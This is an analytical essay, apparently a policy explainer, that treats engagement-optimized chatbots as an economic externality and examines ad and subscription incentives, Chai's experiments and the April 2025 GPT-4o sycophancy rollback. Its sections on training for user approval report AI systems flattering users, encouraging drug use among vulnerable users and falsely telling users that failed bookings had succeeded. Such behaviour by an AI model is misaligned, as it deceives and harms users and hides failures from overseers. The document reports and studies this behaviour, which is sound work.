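# Treating engagement-optimized chatbot behavior as an economic externality

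## Chatbots, attention and the economics of unpriced harm

A chatbot is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, chatbots have become one of the most widely used consumer products in the world, and most users pay nothing. Chatbot companies track engagement, which is how much people use a product (messages sent, minutes spent, days active), and retention, the share of users who come back or keep paying after a given period. A company practices engagement optimization when it trains, selects or designs a chatbot so that either number rises.

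Some critics compare the effects of engagement-optimized chatbots to pollution. A factory that pays nothing for its smoke will produce too much of it, since the people who breathe the smoke have no part in the sale of the factory's goods. Similarly, the critics argue, a chatbot that flatters its users or keeps them up at night causes harm that its price doesn't reflect. The comparison fits some harms much better than others. It is weaker for harm to the users themselves, because they chose to use the chatbot, while the factory's neighbors never agreed to breathe smoke. Economists call harm that people do to themselves without foreseeing it an "internality", and its remedies are partly different.

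### Companions, assistants and their users

Companies offer companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. They offer general-purpose assistant chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, mainly for information and tasks.

Assistants have by far the larger audience. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quoted OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that about half used chatbots and roughly a quarter did so daily, including 4% who did so almost constantly. ChatGPT reached 44% of adults, while Character.AI reached about one in ten at most.

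Many people still use assistants for company. In the same survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Only half of adults use chatbots, so the 10% who use them for emotional support or advice make up about one chatbot user in five. One in five adults under 30 say they use chatbots this way, twice the share among all adults (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

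British surveys help show which products these people use. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, cites a survey by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. Around a third of respondents had used AI for emotional support in the past year, but only 5% had used a product marketed for companionship. The gap between a third in Britain and a tenth in America probably has a lot to do with who answered and how the question was worded. In another British survey, ChatGPT was the preferred companion among teenagers who used AI companions. JCOTS also describes a six-month study that found participants often began with a task and drifted into more intimate conversation.

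JCOTS concludes that a legal distinction between companions and assistants is not meaningful. That goes a little far, because a chatbot's intended purpose evidently still matters. In a test cited in the same report, assistants responded appropriately to teenagers in a mental health emergency more than 80% of the time, and companions only 22% of the time. Still, a rule that covered only companions would miss most of the people who use chatbots for company.

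### The attention economy

In the attention economy, companies compete for people's limited time and attention, often by giving a product away and selling advertisers access to the audience. Commercial television worked this way for decades before social media did. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, laid out the basic idea in 1971: information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce.

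Chatbots have now partly joined this market. OpenAI reports in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that advertising on ChatGPT reached $1 billion in annualized revenue less than 200 days after launch, and that it supports the free tier. The company also sells subscriptions, business products and developer access priced by usage. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, estimates that roughly one in twelve weekly users pays, including those on business subscriptions.

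The price of an extra hour of chatting matters more to the economic analysis than the monthly bill. Economists call the cost or benefit of one more unit the marginal cost or benefit. Free users pay nothing for an extra hour, and neither do subscribers, up to any usage limit, because their monthly fee is the same after two hours as after forty. Users may have to look at advertisements, but that is a burden they notice as they go.

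A price of zero is a problem only when an extra hour of use does harm that the person deciding on it does not take into account. Another hour of radio is also free, and few people think this leads to too much listening.

### Externalities, Pigou and Coase

An externality is a cost or benefit that affects people outside a transaction and that its price leaves out. Factory smoke is the standard example of a cost. An example of a benefit is a chatbot teaching someone first aid that they later use to help a stranger. With chatbots, the people outside the transaction are everyone except the user and the company, including the user's partner, children and friends, and strangers affected by the user's later actions.

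The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic remedy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which is for the government to tax the harmful activity by an amount equal to the marginal harm that the taxed party would otherwise ignore. Such a tax is called a Pigouvian levy. Suppose that each extra ton of smoke does $20 of damage. Under a tax of $20 a ton, the factory will clean up every ton it can for less than $20 and pay the tax on the rest. On Pigou's reasoning, the remaining smoke should not be removed, because removing it would cost more than the damage it does.

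In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase replied that a tax may be unnecessary. One of his cases was an English lawsuit between a doctor and a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor's consulting room. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the noise costs the doctor $100 a week and the confectioner could silence the machinery for $60 a week. If the law gives the doctor a right to quiet, the confectioner will spend the $60. If the law gives the confectioner a right to make noise, the doctor can offer $80 a week for silence, and both come out ahead. The noise stops either way, and the law determines only who pays to stop it.

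Coase stressed that his argument depends on low bargaining costs. The affected people have to be few enough to negotiate and have to know about the harm. Where bargaining costs are high, he wanted to compare the real alternatives, including the costs and mistakes of government action, rather than assume that a tax would be best.

Only some of the people affected by a person's chatbot use can bargain with the user. A partner who feels neglected can raise the problem, and the couple can work out an arrangement without the state. A young child who gets less of a parent's attention cannot negotiate. Neither can a stranger who is harmed because a chatbot encouraged a user's delusion, since the stranger did not know about the conversation.

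### Harm to the user

Users are in a different position because they deal with the company directly. Suppose someone starts an evening of chatting knowing they will lose an hour of sleep. They have already weighed that loss against the pleasure of the conversation, as a drinker does with a hangover. If the company makes its chatbot worse for them, they can leave or pay for a better one. The lost sleep harms no bystander, so it is not an externality in the strict sense. Coase's reasoning is also strongest here, since the two parties are already doing business.

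The reasoning fails if the user does not foresee the harm. An internality is a cost that a person imposes on their later self and fails to weigh when choosing. The later self who wakes up exhausted had no way to bargain over the previous night's choice.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, study how such costs could arise with smartphones and social media. They define digital addiction as a combination of self-control problems, where people use something more than they would have chosen for themselves in advance, and habit formation, where use today raises the desire to use tomorrow. Habit formation creates an internality when people choose as if the habit did not exist or expect to stop sooner than they will. A habit alone does not create one, because people who know they are forming a habit can take it into account. In the paper's model, self-control problems cause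 31% of social media use, a figure that may not carry over to chatbots.

The obvious objection is that somebody has to decide which version of the user is right. Allcott and colleagues grant that the natural interpretation of long hours online is that people get a great deal out of them. A heavy user whom a regulator sees as an addict may be a lonely person who has found something that helps and who knows its drawbacks. The best available answer is to judge people's use by their own standard. If users set limits in advance and later wish they had kept to them, they have judged for themselves that they chat too much. Establishing an internality therefore requires evidence that users misjudge the damage from heavy use or fail to act on their own judgment, not just proof that the use is heavy or damaging.

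An internality can therefore justify correction, but not necessarily the same correction as an externality. Because the harm is their own, users have reason to act on better information or use a tool for setting limits. They have much less reason to change when told about harm to strangers.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Someone who has chatted for *h* hours in a week perceives the value of an extra hour as 10 − *h* dollars. An hour seems worth almost $10 at the start of the week, about $5 after five hours, and nothing after ten. Because the person pays nothing per hour, they keep chatting until *h* = 10.

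The true long-run value of an extra hour is 7 − *h* dollars, counting lost sleep and other costs the person fails to foresee. This is $3 less than it seems to the person, and that difference is the internality. Each hour also imposes an externality of $1 on other people, who have no easy way to bargain over it. The company spends $1 on computing for each hour.

An extra hour is worth having as long as its true value covers the $2 that it costs other people and the company. Setting 7 − *h* equal to 2 gives *h* = 5, which is the best number of hours. The person will stop there only if the price equals what another hour seems to be worth at that point, which is 10 − 5, or $5. The corrective price is therefore $5 an hour: $3 for the internality, $1 for the externality and $1 for computing. Only the first $4 is a Pigouvian levy, because computing is an ordinary cost that the company could charge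 for without one.

Without the corrective price, the person chats for five hours too many. The net loss on an extra hour is its $2 cost minus its true value, or 2 − (7 − *h*), which simplifies to *h* − 5 dollars. It grows steadily from zero at the fifth hour to $5 at the tenth. On a graph the total is a triangle five hours wide and $5 high, so the weekly loss is ½ × 5 × 5, or $12.50. Other prices give other results:

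| Price per hour | What the price covers | Hours chosen | Weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Nothing | 10 | $12.50 |
| $1 | Computing | 9 | $8.00 |
| $2 | Computing and harm to others | 8 | $4.50 |
| $5 | Computing, harm to others and unforeseen harm to the user | 5 | $0 |
| $10 | Far more than the costs | 0 | $12.50 |

The last row amounts to a ban. With these numbers, a ban does exactly as much damage as free access because it eliminates the good hours along with the bad ones.

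The right price also depends on whether the $3 internality exists. If the person judged the value of chatting correctly, the best amount is eight hours and the right price is $2. Charging $5 would then cause a loss of $4.50 a week, which, with these numbers, equals the loss from charging $2 when the internality does exist.

The $12.50 figure also does not account for who receives the money. At $5 an hour, the person pays $25 a week for five hours of chatting whose true value to them is $22.50. When chatting was free, they got $20 of true value. The corrective price benefits society as a whole, but the user it was partly meant to protect is worse off unless they get some of the revenue back.

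### Four links

The example assumes most of what critics of engagement optimization would have to show. Their argument has four steps, and it fails if any step fails.

1. **Companies gain from retention.** This is less obvious than it sounds, because every free hour costs the company computing power. There has to be revenue, now or later, that makes a returning user worth having.
2. **Retention shapes behavior.** The wish to keep users has to change what chatbots write, through training, through the choice of which version to release or through product design. Nobody has to intend any harm. JCOTS notes that design features can create risks whether or not a developer means to manipulate anyone.
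3. **The behavior causes harm.** It is not enough that heavy users are often unhappy, since unhappy people may simply chat more. JCOTS finds a growing body of evidence for a correlation between chatbot use and emotional harm, but little evidence so far that particular design features cause such harm across the population.
4. **Someone other than the company bears the harm.** A company that paid for the damage in full, through lost customers or in court, would already have every reason to prevent it. The cost has to land on a third party, or on a user who did not see it coming. A user who foresaw the harm and chatted anyway has already counted it.

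## Why chatbot companies gain from keeping users

Every free hour of chatting uses computing power the company pays for, so whether it wants a user back the next day depends on how it makes money. A small model helps show how this incentive differs between advertising, subscriptions and other sources of revenue.

### Retention effort under advertising

Let *e* be a company's retention effort, meaning whatever it does to keep people using its chatbot, from faster answers to a more affectionate personality. The effort costs *k*(*e*) dollars per user, and each user's hours of chatting, *h*(*e*), rise with it. Each hour brings in *r* dollars from advertisers and uses *c* dollars of computing. The company's profit per user is therefore (*r* − *c*)*h*(*e*) − *k*(*e*). It will keep adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns:

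(*r* − *c*)*h*′(*e*) = *k*′(*e*)

On the left, *h*′(*e*) is the number of extra hours that one more unit of effort produces, and *r* − *c* is the profit on each of those hours. The right side is the cost of that unit of effort.

As an invented example, suppose a user chats for 10 hours a month without any retention effort, and each unit of effort adds an hour. If *e* units cost *e*²/100 dollars, the next unit costs about *e*/50 dollars. If an hour earns 30 cents from advertising and uses 10 cents of computing, the company profits from adding effort until *e* = 10, when the user chats for 20 hours a month. If computing costs 25 cents an hour, the company stops at 2.5 units. At 30 cents or more it makes no effort, and above 30 cents it would save money if its free users logged off.

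Chatbot companies have a stronger incentive to keep people chatting when computing gets cheaper or advertisements become more valuable. A user's lost sleep doesn't reduce profit unless it makes the user leave. An extra hour of chatting adds the same profit whether it comes from better answers or more flattery.

### Subscriptions, caps and purchases

With a flat subscription, an extra hour is pure cost to the company, which gains only when the user renews. If the monthly price is *p* and the chance of renewal is *s*(*e*), the best level of effort satisfies

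*s*′(*e*)[*p* − *c* · *h*(*e*)] = *k*′(*e*) + *s*(*e*) · *c* · *h*′(*e*)

When a chatbot company works to keep users, it earns profit from extra renewals but pays for that effort and for the computing used in the extra hours of use. The most profitable subscriber would pay every month and rarely log in, but people who rarely use a product tend to cancel it.

Subscriptions weaken a company's incentive to lengthen sessions but don't remove it. If a subscriber pays $20 and chats for 20 hours, at a cost to the company of 10 cents an hour, the company's margin is $18. Raising the chance of renewal by one percentage point is then worth 18 cents, which covers nearly two more hours of chatting. A subscription company can therefore easily afford longer sessions if they make users more likely to renew.

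The heaviest users are the exception. At 10 cents an hour, anyone who chats for more than 200 hours a month costs more than they pay, so companies set usage caps. If users can pay to continue past the cap, extra hours become profitable again. In November 2026 OpenAI corrected a billing mistake and told subscribers that they would reach their limits 40% faster on GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, heavy users might have to buy credits or a more expensive plan. A cap gives people a reason to stop, but the company bases it on computing costs rather than harm.

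In-app purchases reward attachment more directly, because a few devoted users who buy extra features can bring in more revenue than many casual ones. A company that takes a commission on purchases made through its AI shopping agent gains from repeat purchases, not long conversations. It may be tempted to recommend whatever pays the highest commission, but that conflict of interest has little to do with overuse.

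| Source of revenue | Effect of an extra hour on profit | What the company wants most |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | A gain if advertising earns more than computing costs | Many hours from many users |
| Flat subscription | A small loss | Renewals |
| Subscription with paid extra use | A loss below the cap, a gain above it | Users who hit the cap and pay |
| In-app purchases | A loss unless it leads to a purchase | Attached users who spend |
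| Shopping commissions | A loss unless it leads to a sale | Users who buy through the agent |

### The contrast with social media

The economics of chatbots differ from those of social media in two ways. An extra hour of scrolling costs a social media company almost nothing, while a chatbot company has to pay for the computing behind every reply. Social media also has network effects, meaning that each user makes the service more attractive to others. If every extra hour from one user draws in *n* hours from other people, the advertising condition becomes *r*(1 + *n*)*h*′(*e*) = *k*′(*e*). Using the earlier numbers with no computing cost and *n* = 0.5, the company stops at 22.5 units of effort instead of 10.

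In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre think tank, Goutbeek (2026) argues that network effects let social media companies make their products worse without losing users. People who left Facebook lost touch with friends who stayed. Meta, which owns Facebook, earned 99% of its $164.5 billion in 2024 revenue from advertising. Chatbot users can switch more freely because their friends don't have to switch too.

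Goutbeek argues that emotional attachment can bind people to a chatbot instead. The evidence for this is fairly good. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, attached users protested, and the company brought it back within days. Claypool (2026), in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, notes that OpenAI restored access for paying users. Attachment to the model therefore gave people a reason to subscribe.

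The comparison with social media therefore seems more convincing for users' attachment than for the time they spend. As long as computing is a substantial cost, chatbot companies have less reason than Facebook to lengthen every session. That difference will shrink if computing gets cheaper relative to what advertisers pay.

### How the main companies make money

Advertising on ChatGPT began in February 2026. By October, OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers* that Amazon pays to reach shoppers on ChatGPT while blocking the programs OpenAI uses to collect web pages.

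In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said annualized advertising revenue had reached $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays and $1 billion in August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that the latest figure followed a spike on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year, and may not last.

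Advertising made up roughly 4% to 6% of OpenAI's total annualized revenue, which was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Spread over 1.2 billion users, the higher advertising figure of $3 billion is $2.50 a year each. A subscriber on a $20 monthly plan pays $240 a year, almost a hundred times as much. For now, OpenAI has far more to gain from turning a free user into a subscriber than from lengthening a free user's session.

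In October 2025, Meta announced plans to use people's chats with its AI products to target advertising. It can therefore profit from a conversation without placing advertisements in it, because what a person tells Meta AI can raise the value of the advertisements they see on Facebook or Instagram. In the model, *r* would then include the value of what the user reveals, which gives Meta a reason to encourage personal conversation in particular.

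Most companion companies offer a free version alongside paid subscriptions or features. Character.AI, which announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, had claimed 20 million monthly users, and Claypool cites average use of up to 93 minutes a day. Goutbeek calls this nearly eight times the average ChatGPT session, but that compares a full day's use with a single session. Users who spend an hour and a half a day on a service are expensive to serve if few of them pay.

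Replika and a similar app, Chai, also sell upgrades to a free product. Replika at one point began charging for erotic messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that some users were distraught and said in online forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. Replika had found in internal research that heavy users tended to be struggling with their physical or mental health, according to a business school case study that Claypool cites. The people most willing to pay for a companion may be those who find it hardest to stop using it.

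The companion app market is small. The app data firm Appfigures counted 337 companion apps with revenue and projected that they would bring in over $120 million in 2025, an average of about $360,000 per app. Many of the companies that make these apps are probably under more pressure than OpenAI to earn money from each user soon.

### Advertising against subscriptions

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models the choice between advertising and subscription revenue for AI systems that answer questions directly, such as ChatGPT. For each question from a free user, the company decides whether to include an advertisement, and the user then reads the answer or goes elsewhere. Good experiences with ad-free answers make users more likely to stay and eventually subscribe, while repeated advertisements drive some of them away permanently.

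The company's best policy is a cutoff rule. It should show an advertisement when

*R* · *P* ≥ β(*F*<sub>free</sub> − *F*<sub>ad</sub>)

Here *R* is the advertising revenue if the user reads the answer, and *P* is the chance that they do. *F*<sub>free</sub> and *F*<sub>ad</sub> are the future profits the company expects from that user after an ad-free answer and after one with an advertisement, and β is the weight, between 0 and 1, the company gives those future profits. If an advertisement would earn 2 cents and the user has a 50% chance of reading the answer, the company should show it only if the expected loss of future profit is at most 1 cent.

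In the model, both kinds of answer cost the same to produce, so computing costs don't affect the company's immediate choice between them. They still matter when a user is close to subscribing. The company has more reason to use ad-free answers to persuade that user to subscribe if free users are expensive to serve, and less reason if subscribers are.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated 500 users over 20 rounds. A company that always showed advertisements earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers, and switching to ad-free answers later didn't fully reverse those losses. Never showing advertisements did worse when free answers were expensive to compute or advertising was especially profitable. Stronger competition moved the best policy toward ad-free answers because annoyed users could switch to a competitor.

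In an extension of the model, Zhang and colleagues define welfare as the company's profit plus the user's benefit. They prove that the most profitable choice is also the best one for welfare whenever its profit advantage is large enough. They conclude that profit and welfare can conflict only when the company's options are almost equally profitable.

That conclusion is too generous, because a company could have a clear preference and still fall well short of the advantage the proof requires. The required advantage is 2*U* + 2βε/(1 − β), where *U* is the largest benefit or harm to the user from a single question, and ε is at least as large as *U*. With the simulation's β of 0.95, this is at least 40 times *U*. Profit and welfare may also agree below this threshold, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

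The model also leaves out most of what worries critics of engagement optimization. In the model, more experience with ad-free answers always makes users more loyal, nobody forms a habit they later regret, and welfare excludes third parties. The result shows that companies have reason to limit an annoyance that users notice, but not that they have reason to limit harm in general.

### The Code Orange memo

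In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

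Under a target for daily users, someone who asks one question a day counts as much as someone who chats for six hours, as one would expect from a subscription business. The memo is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI wanted people to come back more often, but weak evidence that it wanted longer conversations.

ChatGPT carried no advertisements in October 2025, so an additional free user brought costs and no immediate revenue. The likely payoff was future subscriptions, future advertising and investor confidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe OpenAI as under enormous pressure to justify its valuation, which was then $500 billion.

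### Competition, reputation and usefulness

OpenAI gives a more benign explanation. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. This is surely right for much of ChatGPT's use. People who get a wrong answer about a spreadsheet are less likely to come back, so a company that wants to keep them has to give better answers. On this view, retention measures quality, and competition pushes companies to serve users well.

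Companies do respond to complaints. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, after users objected to its flattery. That August, the company released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Outside experts judged it safer.

However, the safer model had a commercial cost. The Information's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's growth slowed after the release, as users complained of a colder personality and a smaller improvement in ability than they had expected. ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users early in 2026, short of the billion OpenAI's leaders had hoped for by the end of 2025. The Code Orange message came during that slowdown. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to make its chatbot more appealing, and some users had preferred the less careful version.

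Replika disabled erotic roleplay after Italian authorities began investigating possible harm to children. Users reacted as if they had lost a partner, and the company restored the feature for some of them. It was under pressure from the regulator to restrict the chatbot and from customers to restore it, and a company that depends on renewals can't ignore its customers for long.

Competition works best against faults that users can see, such as slow answers, too many advertisements or clumsy flattery. It does much less to reduce costs that users don't foresee or that fall on someone else, because preventing those costs wins a company few customers. Return visits don't reflect these costs either. In the worked example with the $3 internality, the user kept coming back for hours that seemed worthwhile but weren't, and the company would have recorded excellent retention.

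None of this shows that people return to ChatGPT mainly for warmth or flattery. OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had recovered in early 2026 because of two updates, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The updates made the chatbot warmer but also better at workplace tasks, so it is unclear which change brought people back.

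## How user approval and return visits shape what chatbots say

Companies can try to keep users when they train a chatbot, choose which version to release, and add features such as memory, notifications and characters.

At each point, a company can aim for retention or for approval, which is a user's good opinion of an answer, expressed for example with a thumbs-up. A company that trains for approval may raise retention without trying to, because people tend to return to a chatbot whose answers they like. But the two can diverge, since a user can love an answer and not need the chatbot again for a week, or dislike its last message and stay to argue.

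### Reward signals in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI combines several of these scores, called reward signals, which measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

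The weights on these signals matter a great deal. As an invented example, suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and a company scores possible answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for approval. An honest answer gets 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval. A flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and accuracy has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer wins when

0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* > 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

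This simplifies to *w* < 1/3. If the company raises the weight on approval from 30% to 35%, training starts to favor flattery, even though nobody at the company decided the chatbot should flatter people.

Retention is harder to use as a reward signal than user approval. A user may return days later, after dozens of replies, so it is difficult to credit the visit to any one of them. A thumbs-up is immediate and applies to a particular answer, so it is easier to train on approval, or on some other quick signal, and check retention afterward.

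### Chai's experiments

In 2023, the companion app company Chai selected its chatbot's replies to keep users chatting. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) states that a social chatbot should be optimized for engagement and entertainment. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message. Without changing the chatbot itself, the app used a second, much smaller model to estimate how likely each reply was to keep the user chatting, then sent the one with the highest estimate.

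The researchers labeled the training data automatically, using records of past conversations. They counted a reply as engaging if the user went on to send more messages, and counted the last reply or replies before the user left as failures.

They then ran A/B tests, which give different versions of a live product to randomly chosen users and compare their behavior. The method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention after 30 days by up to 30%. These are relative increases, so a chatbot that would have kept 10 of 100 users would keep up to 13.

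Choosing among 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but it also quadrupled the computing cost of writing them, so the company stayed with four. One extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

The most useful experiment compared different things the smaller model could predict. Chai's app has a button for requesting a different reply. People presumably press it when they don't like the one they got, so not pressing it is a rough sign of approval.

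| What the smaller model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

On this app, aiming for acceptable replies raised retention twice as much as aiming to prolong conversations, though it barely lengthened them. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the difference is probably real.

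Explicit ratings were less useful. When users rated a reply, they gave it the top score of four stars 84% of the time, and predicting four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

The results fit OpenAI's argument that people return to a chatbot because it is good. Users are likely to ask for another reply when the first makes no sense, and avoiding such replies is quality control. Irvine and colleagues assumed that longer conversations were more enjoyable and did not measure how users fared. Their experiments are strong evidence that a company can raise retention by changing what its chatbot says, but they don't show whether the change was bad for anyone.

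### Training on simulated approval

Chai's method only picked among replies that its chatbot would have written anyway. Training a model on approval can also teach it to write things it would not have written before. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model from Meta. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the model on the rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

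In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error that the user could not see. The others involved political questions and advice about whether to try something risky for the first time.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot therapist encouraged drug use, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

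The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. Background information about these users suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in this group and gave everyone else suitable advice. It still did so when the researchers removed the direct hints about gullibility.

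A company could easily miss a problem like this. An A/B test that compares averages would mostly reflect the 98% of users who got good advice. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant.

Williams and colleagues found that adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. This filtering stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant began talking users out of their trips instead.

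The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers designed the users, including some who rewarded harmful answers, which the model then learned to give. The researchers also chose the 2% share of vulnerable users, so it isn't an estimate of how many real users are vulnerable. Still, the experiments show that a model can learn to treat such users differently even when there are few of them.

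A company could get this result without aiming for retention. Williams and colleagues rewarded approval within conversations of one or two exchanges, and return visits played no part. They also tried rewarding the model over as many as ten exchanges, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. Whether training for long-term retention would lead to worse manipulation is unknown.

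### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case with real users is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. It involved both approval and return visits.

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial inside the company, where researchers had cared more about whether their demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important metric.

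For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o. They kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those on some users. The winner was a version called HH internally. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought something seemed wrong with it. One member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

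OpenAI released HH anyway, starting on Thursday, April 24, and finishing the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential.

By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, called GG, which took about 24 hours.

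Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding. The rollback removed the most obvious flattery, but hundreds of millions of people were still using a model that Altman considered too flattering.

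### Two accounts of the decision

OpenAI published an explanation on May 2. The update had combined several changes that each looked good separately, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that, together, the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is the same problem as in the business plan example, where giving approval slightly more weight changes which answer scores highest.

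Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources gave the same cause, saying OpenAI's teams found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Both accounts also say that OpenAI gave more weight to good results from test users than to the doubts of experienced staff, a choice the company called wrong.

The accounts from OpenAI and its employees differ on whether anyone identified the problem before the release. OpenAI said its expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. That is hard to reconcile with a Slack channel about sycophancy, unless the discussion there never reached the formal review. The employees' account makes the release look more like a decision to trust the numbers than an oversight.

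Another detail missing from OpenAI's post is the employees' claim that HH brought people back more often, which matters for the externality argument. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but it explains the release by saying that test users liked the model. Only the employees reported the increase in return visits, though nothing in the post contradicts them.

Both measures favored HH, so we can't tell how much return visits mattered. OpenAI might well have released it because people preferred its answers, even if nobody had counted return visits. The case is strong evidence that training for approval changed how ChatGPT behaved, but weaker evidence that pursuing retention did.

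Still, if flattery makes people a little more likely to come back, and a company keeps releasing the version that gets the most return visits in A/B tests, its chatbot will become more flattering over time even if nobody trains it on approval. An A/B test chooses between whole models much as Chai's filter chose between single replies.

OpenAI's A/B test could measure what HH gained from flattery, but the company had no comparable measure of the downside, which appeared only as a feeling among staff. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former chief technologists at US government agencies, notes that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already had a rule against sycophancy. But OpenAI's release process included no test for it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

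There are other partial explanations. Georgetown Law cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. It also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing that April. Neither rules out the reward signal as a cause, but both suggest that a more careful company could have used the same ratings with less damage.

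### Memory, notifications and personalities

A company can also pursue retention without retraining its model. A notification can bring someone back to an app without changing the chatbot's replies. Memory lets a chatbot refer to earlier conversations, which makes it more useful and harder to replace. OpenAI said that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Memory's effect on sycophancy is worth watching because memory could supply the kind of personal cues that the model in Williams and colleagues' study used to identify vulnerable users.

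Product features can also counter these pressures. In 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT suggest breaks during long sessions. It also began letting users choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly", which gives them a way to avoid flattery or get more warmth, depending on what they prefer.

Companion apps also give the chatbot a character with apparent needs. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that a companion that appears distressed triggers the user's urge to look after others. A user who leaves then loses a source of comfort and also feels they are abandoning someone in need.

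### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

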